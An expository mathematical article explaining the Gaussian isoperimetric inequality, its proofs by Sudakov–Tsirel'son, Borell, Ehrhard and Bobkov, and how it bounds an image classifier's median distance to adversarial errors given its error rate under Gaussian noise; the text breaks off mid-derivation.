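# The Gaussian isoperimetric bound: how a classifier's error rate under random noise limits its distance from adversarial errors

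## Error sets, Gaussian noise and the distance to the nearest error

The Gaussian isoperimetric bound, a result from geometry and probability, relates a classifier's error rate under random noise to its distance from adversarial errors, which are mistakes caused by small, deliberately chosen changes to an input. For example, if a classifier errs on 1% of the copies of an input made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, then at least half of those copies lie within a distance of about 0.23 of a point where the classifier errs.

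The bound holds for any classifier, such as a neural network, a linear rule or a lookup table, and does not depend on the number of input coordinates. It follows from a geometric theorem of 1974–1975, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applied to noisy copies of individual images. Most of the notation here follows that paper.

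CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of total length 0.23, spread evenly over all of them, moves each number by about 0.004, roughly one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The noise moves a typical number by about 25 steps. Most people would notice the noise at once but would not see the extra change.

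### Classifiers and their error sets

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. An input is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Distance means ℓ2 (straight-line) distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate.

The analysis starts from one clean input x0, without added noise, and its true label c(x0). The error set E is the set of all points that the classifier labels incorrectly. Noisy photographs have no recorded true labels, so Ford and colleagues adopt the convention that a perturbed input keeps the label of the clean one. If x0 is a photograph of a cat, E consists of every point to which the classifier gives any label other than "cat".

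Other authors define an adversarial error slightly differently. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separated three definitions, which Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) revisit in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The first counts a perturbed input x′ as an error if its prediction differs from that of the original input x0, f(x′) ≠ f(x0). The second, stricter definition requires the prediction to differ from the true label of x′, f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The third requires it to differ from the true label of x0, f(x′) ≠ c(x0), and is equivalent to the convention above. The three definitions coincide when the classifier is right on x0 and the perturbation doesn't change the true label, because f(x0), c(x0) and c(x′) are then the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expect this to hold nearly always for accurate classifiers and small perturbations.

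The convention works less well for large perturbations. Enough noise turns the cat into static, and E around the cat also includes genuine photographs of dogs correctly labelled "dog". The theorem still holds, since it applies to any set E that has a well-defined probability, but not every point in E is then a mistake. At small distances, treating E as a set of mistakes seems safe. Ford and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, whose images are much larger than those in CIFAR-10, and searched for the changes that most reduce a standard measure of visual similarity. At ℓ2 distances below 5, the results still looked almost identical to the originals.

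### Gaussian noise and the noise error rate

To make a noisy copy of x0, add to each coordinate an independent random number from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. The usual notation for the distribution of the copies is N(x0, σ²I), where the identity matrix I stands for coordinates that vary independently and by the same amount. A random draw X from this distribution is a typical noisy point. The noise error rate μ is the probability that such a draw lands in the error set:

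μ = P[X ∈ E], where X ~ N(x0, σ²I).

Subtracting x0 from X and dividing by σ gives a standard Gaussian point Z, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The Gaussian measure of a set is the probability that Z lands in it. So μ is the Gaussian measure of E after the same shift and rescaling, and a theorem about standard Gaussian points applies to every clean input and every noise scale.

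Running the classifier on noisy copies of an input and counting the errors gives an estimate of μ. Ten errors in 1,000 copies suggest a rate of 1%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. The distance to the nearest error, d(x, E), is the ℓ2 distance from a point x to the closest member of E, and it is much harder to find. Ford and colleagues point out that computing it exactly for a neural network means solving an NP-hard problem (a kind for which no efficient general method is known) for each input. They instead search for errors with an algorithm that changes the input step by step in the direction that most raises the classifier's loss, though a nearer error than the one it finds may exist. The bound is appealing largely because it turns an easily measured error rate into an upper limit on distances that are hard to compute exactly.

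### The function Φ and its inverse

The conversion runs through the cumulative distribution function of the one-dimensional standard normal distribution, written Φ. For a number t, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw comes out at t or below:

Φ(t) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ e^(−u²/2) du, with u running from −∞ to t.

The inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability μ and returns the threshold below which a standard normal draw falls with probability μ.

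| Probability μ | One draw in | Φ⁻¹(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | −1.28 |
| 0.01 | 100 | −2.33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | −3.09 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | −4.75 |

Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative when the error rate μ is below one half, so the bound, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), includes a minus sign. The magnitude of Φ⁻¹(μ) grows very slowly as μ falls. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million removes 9,999 of every 10,000 errors but only about doubles that magnitude.

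A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, links the one-dimensional function to a set in 3,072 dimensions. A linear two-class classifier divides the input space with a single flat cut, so its error set around a clean input is a half-space. Suppose the clean input x0 is on the correct side of the boundary, at distance t from it. Whether a noisy copy of x0 crosses the boundary depends only on how far the noise moves it perpendicular to the boundary.

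The inner product of a standard Gaussian vector with a fixed vector has mean 0 and variance equal to the fixed vector's squared length (Wegner, 2021, *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*). For noise of scale σ, the movement along any direction of length 1 is therefore normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension n. The chance that it exceeds t is Φ(−t/σ). With σ = 0.1 and t = 0.233, this is Φ(−2.33), or 1%. The 0.23 in the opening paragraph is the distance at which a flat boundary cuts off 1% of the noisy copies.

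### How far a noisy copy lies from the clean input

In high dimension, almost all noisy copies of the clean input x0 lie close to a sphere of radius σ√n around it, in a shell that is thin compared with the radius. Hardly any are near x0 itself, even though the Gaussian density is highest there.

The squared length of Z is the sum of its n squared coordinates. When σ = 1, each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2. The coordinates are independent, so the means and variances add, and the squared length has mean n and variance 2n (Wegner derives both in a few lines). For a 3,072-dimensional image, the mean is 3,072 and the standard deviation is √6,144 ≈ 78. The square roots of 3,072 − 78, 3,072 and 3,072 + 78 are about 54.7, 55.4 and 56.1, so a spread of 78 in the squared length becomes a spread of about 0.7 in the length. This spread is about the same in any high dimension. Near √n,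 a small change in the squared length changes the length by that amount divided by 2√n, and √(2n)/(2√n) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which does not depend on n.

Multiplying by σ shows that, for any σ, the noise has length about σ√n with a spread of about 0.7σ. This spread agrees with the exact calculation by Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, which found that the variance of the length tends to σ²/2 as n grows. The mean length is about σ√n(1 − 1/(4n)), according to the expansion in *The random analyst* (2026), so at n = 3,072 it is less than one part in ten thousand below σ√n.

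Wegner also ran the simulation, with 100 random points in each of several dimensions and σ = 1. The average length was 3.05 for n = 10, 10.10 for n = 100, 100.03 for n = 10,000 and 1,000.03 for n = 1,000,000. The variance stayed between 0.33 and 0.54 from one dimension to a million, with no visible trend. What changes with dimension is the spread relative to the length. Ford and colleagues compare two cases at σ = 0.1. In three dimensions σ√n is 0.17, and a spread of 0.07 is a large part of that, so lengths vary a good deal from draw to draw. In 3,072 dimensions σ√n is 5.54, and the same spread of 0.07 amounts to little more than 1%. (One sentence in their text gives the radius of the sphere as σ. Their figure and their arithmetic use σ√n, which is correct.)

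The noise vector is 5.54 long but moves the input by only about 0.1 along any direction fixed in advance, because a random vector in high dimension is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) ranks this fact as perhaps more valuable than the concentration of lengths. For n = 3,072, the angle between the noise and a fixed direction is typically within a degree or so of a right angle. Noise more than twenty times as long as the distance to a flat boundary can therefore fail to cross it 99 times out of 100.

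### Clean inputs and noisy copies

The distance from the clean input to its nearest error, d(x0, E), is a single fixed number. Most work on adversarial examples concerns this distance, starting from an ordinary photograph and looking for a small change that fools the classifier. The distance from a noisy copy to its own nearest error, d(X, E), varies from draw to draw, so the bound uses the median. If 1,000 noisy copies are sorted by this distance, the median is the distance halfway down the list. At a noise error rate μ of 1%, about ten of the copies are already errors and have distance zero. If μ is one half or more, the median distance is zero.

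Under the Gaussian isoperimetric bound, the median distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) when μ is below one half.

For a half-space, the clean input and the median noisy copy are the same distance from the nearest error, which probably adds to the confusion between the two distances. If the boundary is 0.23 from x0, the noise is as likely to move the input towards it as away from it, so the median noisy copy is also 0.23 from the boundary. For other error sets, the two distances can be very different. For example, again with n = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.71 of x0 and wrong everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies would then be errors. The clean input would be 5.71 from the nearest error, a very large margin by the standards of adversarial examples. The typical noisy copy, at radius 5.54, would be only about 0.17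 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23.

The reverse can also happen. If the only errors lie in a ball of radius 0.01 whose centre is 0.05 from x0, the clean input is 0.04 from an error, while practically every noisy copy is about 5.5 from one. No realistic number of random draws would hit the ball, so the measured noise error rate is zero. Both classifiers are artificial, and how closely real networks resemble a half-space has to be tested empirically.

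The r-enlargement of E, written E_r, is the set of all points within ℓ2 distance r of E, including E itself. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) defines it this way; Ford and colleagues call it the "extension", and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it the "neighbourhood" or "expansion". Any noisy copy in E_r has an error within distance r, so the median distance is at most r whenever E_r contains at least half of the noisy copies. This leaves a question about sets that no longer involves the classifier: if a set has Gaussian measure μ, how small can the measure of its r-enlargement be?

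## 1974–1975: the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The question of how little a set can grow is much older than Gaussian measure. Its classical form is the isoperimetric problem, which Li and Li describe in *Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality* as finding the plane curve with the smallest perimeter that encloses a given area. The answer is the circle, and in n dimensions it is the ball, which has the smallest surface area for its volume.

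How much a shape's area grows when the shape is enlarged depends on its perimeter. For example, a square of area 1 has perimeter 4, while a disc of area 1 has perimeter 2√π ≈ 3.54. Enlarging the square by a distance r adds a strip of area r along each side and a quarter-disc at each corner, so its area becomes 1 + 4r + πr². The area of the enlarged disc is about 1 + 3.54r + πr². The enlarged disc is therefore smaller than the enlarged square for every r > 0, by r times the difference in perimeter.

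The isoperimetric problem therefore has two equivalent forms, one about the least boundary and one about the least enlargement. Alt's *Gaussian noise stability and Gaussian isoperimetric inequality* connects them with Minkowski's formula, where the size of a boundary is the rate at which the enlargement gains area as r starts to increase from zero.

### Area and perimeter under a Gaussian weight

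Gaussian measure, written γ(A) for a set A, replaces area. The whole space has measure 1, so a set that stretches to infinity can have a small measure. Measure also depends on position, so a disc loses almost all its measure when it moves far from the origin, although its area stays the same.

Perimeter carries over through Minkowski's formula. The Gaussian perimeter P(A) is the rate at which the r-enlargement A_r gains measure at r = 0:

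P(A) = lim (γ(A_r) − γ(A)) / r, as r falls to 0.

Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio (2008), in *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area*, use Gaussian surface area to measure how hard it is for an algorithm to learn a set from Gaussian examples. They note that for a set with a smooth boundary, the limit defining this quantity equals the integral of the Gaussian density over the boundary. A piece of boundary near the origin therefore adds much more to the surface area than a piece of the same size far away, which adds almost nothing.

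Suppose the flat boundary of a half-space lies at distance |a| from the origin. On that boundary, the n-dimensional Gaussian density is the product of φ(a), the one-dimensional standard normal density at a, and a standard Gaussian density in the remaining n − 1 directions. The second factor integrates to 1, so the Gaussian perimeter is φ(a) in every dimension. Its largest value is φ(0) = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, reached when the boundary passes through the origin. (Klivans and colleagues mistakenly give this value as 0.8.) The boundary's ordinary surface area is infinite in two or more dimensions.

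Under this weight, a disc no longer has the smallest perimeter for a given measure. In the plane, a disc of radius ρ centred at the origin has Gaussian measure 1 − e^(−ρ²/2). Its boundary has length 2πρ, and the Gaussian density there is e^(−ρ²/2)/(2π), so its Gaussian perimeter is ρe^(−ρ²/2). Four sets of measure 0.01 compare as follows.

| Set of Gaussian measure 0.01 in the plane | Boundary | Gaussian perimeter |
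|---|---|---|
| Disc centred at the origin | circle of radius 0.142 | 0.140 |
| Everything outside a centred disc | circle of radius 3.03 | 0.0303 |
| Two opposite half-planes | two lines, each 2.58 from the origin | 0.0289 |
| One half-plane | one line, 2.33 from the origin | 0.0267 |

The centred disc has more than five times the perimeter of the half-plane, because its boundary runs through the region where the density is highest.

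### The theorem

Sudakov and Tsirel'son (1974), in *Extremal properties of semi-spaces for spherically symmetrical measures*, published the general result in Russian, in a series of seminar notes from Leningrad. Borell (1975), in *The Brunn-Minkowski Inequality in Gauss Space*, found it independently, in a manuscript that reached the journal on 3 January 1975. Both proved that half-spaces grow the least:

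If γ(A) = Φ(a), then γ(A_r) ≥ Φ(a + r) for every r > 0, with equality when A is a half-space.

The number a is the threshold Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) of the previous section, −2.33 for a set of measure 1%. The lower limit at any r comes from adding r to the threshold and converting back to a probability. A set of measure 1%, whatever its shape and in any number of dimensions, must have an enlargement of measure at least 9.2% at r = 1, 37% at r = 2, 75% at r = 3 and 95% at r = 4. In Tel Aviv University's *Concentration of Gaussian measure* (2005), a set of lecture notes, the same inequality takes the form

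Φ⁻¹(γ(A_r)) − Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) ≥ r.

Measured by its threshold, every set moves up by at least the distance of the enlargement.

Borell's paper leaves the case of equality to "direct computation", which is short. Let H be the half-space of points x with x·u ≤ a, where u is a unit vector. If x is a standard Gaussian point, x·u is a standard normal variable, so γ(H) = Φ(a).

Suppose x lies within distance r of some point y in H. Then x·u = y·u + (x − y)·u. The first term is at most a and the second is at most |x − y| ≤ r, so x·u ≤ a + r. Conversely, if x·u lies between a and a + r, moving x a distance x·u − a ≤ r in the direction −u brings it to the boundary of H. The enlargement H_r is therefore the half-space x·u ≤ a + r, and γ(H_r) = Φ(a + r).

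Borell also proved a version for shrinking. The core of A, meaning the points whose surrounding ball of radius r lies entirely inside A, has measure at most Φ(a − r). This follows from the enlargement version. If the core has measure Φ(b), its r-enlargement has measure at least Φ(b + r) and lies inside A, so Φ(b + r) ≤ Φ(a) and b ≤ a − r.

Neither result depends on n, which is surprising because Gaussian points in high dimensions are far apart. Two independent points in 3,072 dimensions are typically about √(2 × 3,072) ≈ 78 apart. Yet for any set A that holds half the measure, at least 99% of all points lie within 2.33 of A, because a = 0 and Φ(2.33) = 0.99. The Tel Aviv notes describe the same effect for functions. If a function's value changes by no more than the distance moved, then some interval of half-width 2.6 contains that value for at least 99% of Gaussian points, even if the function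 is very complicated and depends on every coordinate.

Borell needed a bound that did not depend on dimension because he was studying random processes with infinitely many coordinates. His example was Brownian motion, a mathematical model of a randomly jittering path. He showed that if such a path reaches a target region within time τ with probability Φ(α), then it comes within ε of the region in that time with probability at least Φ(α + ε/√τ). If the path has a 1% chance of reaching the target within time 1, it has at least a 9.2% chance of coming within distance 1 of it in that time.

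### The perimeter form

The enlargement form contains a statement about perimeters. Subtract γ(A) = Φ(a) from both sides, divide by r and let r fall to zero. The right-hand side becomes the derivative of Φ at a, which is φ(a). With μ = γ(A), this gives

P(A) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(μ)).

The half-space has perimeter exactly φ(a), the smallest of any set with the same measure. For μ = 0.01 the lower limit is φ(−2.33) = 0.0267, the last entry in the table above. For μ = 0.5 it is 0.40. In *Robustness of the Gaussian Concentration Inequality and the Brunn-Minkowski Inequality*, Barchiesi and Julin (2017) write the limit as e^(−s²/2), using s for a, because they omit the factor 1/√(2π) from their definition of perimeter.

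The argument also runs in the other direction, from perimeters to enlargements. Write m(r) = γ(A_r) for the measure after enlargement by r, and a(r) = Φ⁻¹(m(r)) for the corresponding threshold. Enlarging A by r and then by a further small distance s gives the enlargement by r + s. So the rate m′(r) is the Gaussian perimeter of A_r, and the perimeter form applied to A_r gives

m′(r) ≥ φ(a(r)).

Since m(r) = Φ(a(r)), the chain rule gives m′(r) = φ(a(r)) a′(r). Divide by φ(a(r)), which is positive, and what remains is

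a′(r) ≥ 1.

The threshold a(r) rises at a rate of at least 1 per unit of distance. Integrating from 0 to r gives a(r) ≥ a(0) + r, and applying Φ to both sides gives γ(A_r) ≥ Φ(a(0) + r), which is the enlargement form of the inequality.

This derivation assumes that m(r) changes smoothly, which can fail at r = 0. For example, adding every point with all-rational coordinates to a set doesn't change its measure, but these points come arbitrarily close to every point in space, so even the smallest enlargement of the new set has measure 1. Sudden gains like this only help the inequality. Barchiesi and Julin make the step rigorous by proving, for all measurable sets, that the measure gained up to distance r is at least the integral of the perimeters of the enlargements up to r.

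For a half-space, the rate a′(r) is exactly 1 at every distance r. For two opposite half-spaces with total measure 1%, the rate starts at 0.0289/0.0267 ≈ 1.09. When their enlargement reaches measure one half, the two boundaries lie 0.674 from the origin, and the rate is 2φ(0.674)/φ(0) ≈ 1.59. The two half-spaces therefore reach one half after a shorter distance than a single half-space of the same measure.

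### From the sphere to Gaussian space

Sudakov and Tsirel'son, like Borell, started from a theorem about the sphere that goes back to Paul Lévy. By this theorem, among all subsets of a sphere's surface with a given share of its area, a cap (all points within some distance of a pole) has the r-enlargement with the smallest area, where distance is measured along the surface. Borell took the theorem from a 1948 paper by Erhard Schmidt.

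If a point is chosen uniformly at random on the sphere of radius √N in N dimensions, the distribution of its first few coordinates approaches the standard Gaussian as N grows. Borell credits this observation to Henri Poincaré, and it follows from the concentration of lengths in the previous section. Rescaling a standard Gaussian point in N dimensions to length exactly √N gives a uniformly random point on the sphere, because the Gaussian distribution favours no direction. The original length was within about 0.7 of √N, so the rescaling multiplies each coordinate by a factor very close to 1.

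A formula for a single coordinate t makes the limit explicit. Its density on the sphere is proportional to

(1 − t²/N)^((N−3)/2),

which tends to e^(−t²/2) as N grows. For N = 3, an ordinary globe, the exponent is zero and every height is equally likely. For N = 100 and t = 2.33 the expression is about 0.0667, already within 1% of e^(−t²/2), which is about 0.0662.

In these coordinates a cap becomes a half-space. A flat cut through the sphere leaves a cap on one side, so the points whose first coordinate is at most b form a cap, and its share of the sphere tends to Φ(b). Nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with a small share of it extends far from its pole. On a sphere of radius 55.4 in 3,072 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface extends nearly 88 degrees from its pole and stops about 2.33 short of the equator, measured along the surface.

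The proof for a set A in d dimensions with measure Φ(a) then has four steps.

1. Choose any b below a. Let C be the set of points on the sphere whose first d coordinates land in A. The share of C tends to Φ(a), and the share of the cap with first coordinate at most b tends to Φ(b), which is smaller. So for large N the set C is larger than the cap.

2. Enlarge both sets by a distance r along the sphere. By Lévy's theorem, the enlargement of C has at least the share of the enlarged cap.

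3. Return from the sphere to d dimensions. The straight-line distance between two points is at most the distance along the surface, and dropping coordinates cannot increase it. Every point in the enlargement of C therefore has its first d coordinates in A_r. In the limit, γ(A_r) is at least the share of the enlarged cap.

4. Find the enlarged cap. Near the equator the sphere curves very little, so a move of length r along the surface changes the first coordinate by almost exactly r. On a sphere of radius 100, for instance, a move of 2.33 from the equator changes it by 2.3298. In the limit the enlarged cap has share Φ(b + r), so γ(A_r) ≥ Φ(b + r).

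Since b can be as close to a as desired, γ(A_r) ≥ Φ(a + r). The proof leaves a small gap between b and a because, at any finite N, the shares on the sphere only approximate the Gaussian measures. The gap guarantees that the comparison in the first step holds.

Lévy's theorem supplies all the geometry in the proof, and the rest is a passage to the limit. Ehrhard's *Une demonstration de l'inegalite de Borell* (1981) gives the argument in detail, starting from the sphere. Later proofs, some of which avoid the sphere, also settled whether any sets other than half-spaces attain the bound.

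### How much the shape of a set matters

The median distance from a random point to a set A is the smallest r at which A_r has measure one half. With distances in units of the noise scale σ, the theorem guarantees that A_r has measure at least one half once a + r = 0, so the median distance to a set of measure 0.01 is at most 2.33. The figures for other shapes, which fall below 2.33, are calculated here from the normal distribution rather than taken from a paper.

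For a single half-space of measure 0.01, the median distance is the distance from the origin to the boundary, 2.326.

Two opposite half-spaces of measure 0.005 each have boundaries at Φ⁻¹(0.005) = −2.576 and +2.576. After enlargement by r, each has measure Φ(−2.576 + r). Their total measure is one half when each has measure one quarter, so −2.576 + r = Φ⁻¹(0.25) = −0.674 and r = 1.902.

If the set is everything outside a centred ball, a random point's distance from it is the ball's radius minus the point's length. The Tel Aviv notes show that in high dimension, √2 times the difference between that length and √n approaches a standard normal number. The median length is therefore about √n, and only 1% of points are longer than about √n + 2.326/√2. For a ball of that radius, the median distance is 2.326/√2 ≈ 1.645. The approximation is good at n = 3,072, where the exact distribution gives a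 radius of 57.07 and a median length of 55.42, a difference of 1.65.

In the same dimension, a centred ball that contains 1% of the Gaussian measure has radius 53.78. A ball has the least surface area for its volume in ordinary space, but under the Gaussian measure a typical point is 55.42 from the centre and so only 55.42 − 53.78 = 1.64 from this ball.

A set can also combine half-spaces in many directions, such as all points with at least one of their 3,072 coordinates above a threshold t. The chance that every coordinate stays below t is Φ(t)^3072, so the set has probability 0.01 when t = 4.51. The median of the largest coordinate is 3.51, since Φ(3.51)^3072 ≈ 0.5. The distance from a point outside the set is 4.51 minus the point's largest coordinate, so the median distance is 1.00.

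| Set of Gaussian measure 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions | Median distance, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| One half-space | 2.33 |
| Two opposite half-spaces | 1.90 |
| Outside of a centred ball of radius 57.07 | 1.65 |
| Centred ball of radius 53.78 | 1.64 |
| Points with some coordinate above 4.51 | 1.00 |
| Slab within 0.0125 of a flat surface through the origin | 0.66 |

The median distance from a random point to the outside of a ball depends slightly on the dimension n. In one dimension, the outside is a pair of opposite half-lines and the median distance is 1.90. In the plane, the ball's radius is 3.03 and a random point's median distance from the origin is √(2 ln 2) = 1.18, so the median distance to the outside is 1.86. As n grows, it falls towards 1.645.

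No positive lower limit on the median distance holds for all sets. For example, suppose parallel slabs fill space, each 0.001 thick and separated from the next by a gap of 0.1. Their total Gaussian measure is about 1%, the same as every set in the table, but every point is within 0.05 of a slab.

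## 1983–2017: why half-spaces are the extremal sets

The proof through the sphere relies on Lévy's theorem about caps, so it does little to explain why half-spaces have the least boundary for a given Gaussian measure. Later proofs work directly in Gaussian space. They show that a set has more boundary than necessary when it splits into separate pieces or when its neighbouring slices don't line up.

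### Sets on a line

A half-space of measure p has perimeter I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). In one dimension a half-space is a half-line. Replacing a half-line of measure 0.01 with two opposite half-lines of measure 0.005 each raises the perimeter from 0.0267 to 0.0289, the same figures as for half-planes in the previous section.

Two half-lines never have less perimeter than one half-line of the same total probability, because the function I is concave. Its slope at p is −Φ⁻¹(p), and its second derivative is −1/I(p), which is always negative. Since I(0) = 0, concavity gives I(p) + I(q) ≥ I(p + q).

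A bounded interval has the same boundary points as its complement, which consists of two half-lines with measures p and q. The interval's perimeter is therefore I(p) + I(q), which is at least I(p + q). Since I is symmetric around one half, I(p + q) equals I(1 − p − q), the perimeter of a half-line with the same measure as the interval. For several separate intervals, the same bound follows from adding their perimeters and applying the inequality repeatedly. Among sets on the line with a given measure, a half-line thus has the least perimeter, and integrating over the enlargement, as in the previous section, shows that it also grows the least.

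### Ehrhard's symmetrisation

Ehrhard (1983), in *Symétrisation dans l'espace de Gauss*, extended this one-dimensional fact to higher dimensions by rearranging a set one line at a time. Each point is written as (z, t), where t is the coordinate along a chosen direction and z holds the other n − 1 coordinates. The slice of a set A at z is the set of t for which (z, t) lies in A. Replacing each slice with the half-line t ≤ g(z), where the threshold g(z) is chosen to preserve the slice's one-dimensional Gaussian measure, gives a set A* called the symmetral of A. A* has the same measure as A because every slice keeps its measure.

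The disc of measure 0.01 centred at the origin of the plane has radius 0.142. Its vertical slice through the centre has one-dimensional measure 0.113, so the half-line that replaces it starts at Φ⁻¹(0.113) = −1.21. Slices nearer the edge are shorter, so their half-lines start lower. The disc becomes a spike 0.28 wide that extends downwards without end from a tip 1.21 below the origin. The spike's Gaussian perimeter is about 0.095, compared with 0.140 for the disc and 0.0267 for the half-plane of the same measure.

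Symmetrisation never increases the measure of an enlargement. Consider the slice of A_r at z, and compare it with the slice of A at another position z′, at distance d ≤ r from z. Moving from z′ to z uses up d of the allowed distance and leaves √(r² − d²) for movement along the line. The slice of A_r at z therefore contains the slice of A at z′, enlarged by √(r² − d²). By the one-dimensional result, its threshold (Φ⁻¹ of its measure) is at least

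g(z′) + √(r² − d²).

This holds for every z′ within distance r of z, so the threshold is at least G(z), the largest of these values. For the symmetral A*, the threshold is exactly G(z), because its slices are half-lines, which grow by exactly the enlargement distance, and a union of half-lines pointing the same way is the longest one. Every slice of A*_r therefore has at most the measure of the corresponding slice of A_r, so γ(A*_r) ≤ γ(A_r).

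The comparison also shows how a set other than a half-space can grow more than a half-space of equal Gaussian measure when both are enlarged. Its slices may grow faster than half-lines do, or neighbouring slices, once enlarged, may cover different parts of the line instead of lying inside one another.

Cagnetti, Colombo and colleagues state in *Essential connectedness and the rigidity problem for Gaussian symmetrization* that the perimeter of A* is at most that of A, and that if the two are equal, almost every slice of A is already a half-line, counting empty and full lines as half-lines. The effect of a step depends on the direction of the slices. If they run perpendicular to the boundaries of two opposite half-planes, one step turns the pair into a single half-plane. If they run parallel to the boundaries, every slice is either empty or full and the step changes nothing.

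### Repeated steps

A single step usually does not produce a half-space, so the argument has to continue in other directions. Let H be a half-space with the same measure as A, and let u be its outward unit normal. Each step symmetrises along a direction v that makes an acute angle with u, with the half-lines running towards −v. The slices of H along v are already such half-lines, so symmetrising leaves H unchanged.

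Each symmetrisation step also never increases the measure of the symmetric difference of A and H, the set of points that belong to exactly one of them. Suppose that on some line the slices of A and H have measures p and q. After the step, both slices are half-lines pointing the same way, so they differ on a set of measure |p − q|, the smallest possible for slices with those measures. *The Anisotropic Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality and Ehrhard Symmetrization* (2023) states this property for any two sets symmetrised together.

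If A differs from H, some symmetrisation step strictly reduces the difference. Since the two sets have equal measure, A has a part outside H, the excess, and H has a part of the same measure outside A, the gap. Let x be a typical point in the excess and y a typical point in the gap. Because x lies further along u than y, the direction v from y to x makes an acute angle with u. Lines parallel to v near these points pass through both the excess and the gap, and on each of them symmetrisation moves some of the excess into the gap.

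Finitely many steps can bring A as close to H as desired. If the difference from H could not fall below some positive number, there would be a sequence of symmetrised sets whose difference from H approaches that number. Sets with bounded Gaussian perimeter in a fixed dimension have convergent subsequences, so a subsequence would converge to a limit. One further step would bring the limit, and hence the sets near it, closer to H than that number, a contradiction. (If A has infinite perimeter, a tiny initial enlargement makes it finite.) No step increases the measure of the r-enlargement, and in the limit this measure cannot be smaller than that of H_r, so γ(A_r) ≥ γ(H_r) = Φ(a + r).

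Ehrhard's name is also attached to a stronger inequality, which *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) presents as perhaps the most important of the Gaussian isoperimetric type. For sets A and B and a weight λ between 0 and 1, let λA + (1 − λ)B be the set of all weighted averages of a point of A and a point of B. Then

Φ⁻¹(γ(λA + (1 − λ)B)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B)).

The enlargement theorem follows from Ehrhard's inequality. Each point of A_r is the sum of a point of A and a point of the open ball of radius r, so it is also the weighted average, with weights λ and 1 − λ, of a point of A/λ and a point of the ball B_R of radius R = r/(1 − λ). The inequality then gives Φ⁻¹(γ(A_r)) ≥ λΦ⁻¹(γ(A/λ)) + (1 − λ)Φ⁻¹(γ(B_R)). As λ approaches 1, the first term on the right tends to Φ⁻¹(γ(A)). In any fixed dimension, Φ⁻¹(γ(B_R))/R tends to 1 as R grows, so the second term tends to (1 − λ)R = r. Therefore Φ⁻¹(γ(A_r))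 ≥ Φ⁻¹(γ(A)) + r.

### Bobkov's inequality

The perimeter of a symmetral has a convenient formula. Let f(z) be the measure of the slice at z, so that the boundary is the graph of g = Φ⁻¹(f). The Gaussian weight at height g is φ(g) = I(f), and a sloping boundary is longer than a level one by the factor √(1 + |∇g|²). Since I(f)∇g = ∇f, the perimeter is the Gaussian average of √(I(f)² + |∇f|²). The isoperimetric inequality requires this average to be at least I of the total measure, which is the average of f. Written for a smooth function f on n-dimensional space with values between 0 and 1, the requirement is

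I(E f) ≤ E √(I(f)² + |∇f|²),

where E here denotes the average over a standard Gaussian point.

Bobkov (1997), in *An Isoperimetric Inequality on the Discrete Cube*, proved this without any geometry, starting from a coin toss. His two-point inequality concerns any two numbers p and q between 0 and 1. With c = (p + q)/2 and x = (p − q)/2,

I(c) ≤ ½√(I(p)² + x²) + ½√(I(q)² + x²).

For p = 0.02 and q = 0, the left side is I(0.01) = 0.0267. On the right, I(0.02) = 0.0484 and x = 0.01, so the two terms are 0.0247 and 0.005, which sum to 0.0297.

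The proof depends on the identity I·I″ = −1. Define h(x) = I(c + x)² + x² − I(c)². The second derivative of I² is 2I′² + 2I·I″ = 2I′² − 2, and the x² term adds 2, so h″(x) = 2I′(c + x)². Squaring the two-point inequality twice to remove the roots reduces it to

(h(x) − h(−x))² ≤ 8I(c)² (h(x) + h(−x)).

The function I′² equals (Φ⁻¹)² and is convex and symmetric around ½. Convexity makes the second derivative of h(x) + h(−x) at least 4I′(c)², so the sum is at least 2I′(c)²x². By symmetry, we can assume c ≤ ½ and x ≥ 0. Then I′² is no larger at c + x than at c − x, so the difference h(x) − h(−x) is concave in x and is at most its tangent at zero, 4I(c)I′(c)x. The left side of the inequality is therefore at most 16I(c)²I′(c)²x², and the lower bound on the sum makes the right side at least that large.

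Bobkov also proved that I is the largest continuous function that vanishes at 0 and 1 and satisfies the two-point inequality. The steps below show that any such function J gives a lower bound J(p) on the perimeter of every set of measure p. A half-space of measure p has perimeter exactly I(p), so J(p) cannot exceed I(p).

#### From one coin to many

A sequence of n coin tosses is a corner of a cube, a list of n signs. For a function f on these corners, the discrete gradient collects half the change in f from flipping each coin, and |∇f|² is the sum of the squares of these half-changes. The inequality extends to n coins by induction. Split f into f₀ and f₁ according to the result of the last coin, and let p and q be their averages. On the half where the last coin gives f₀,

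|∇f|² = |∇f₀|² + ((f₀ − f₁)/2)²,

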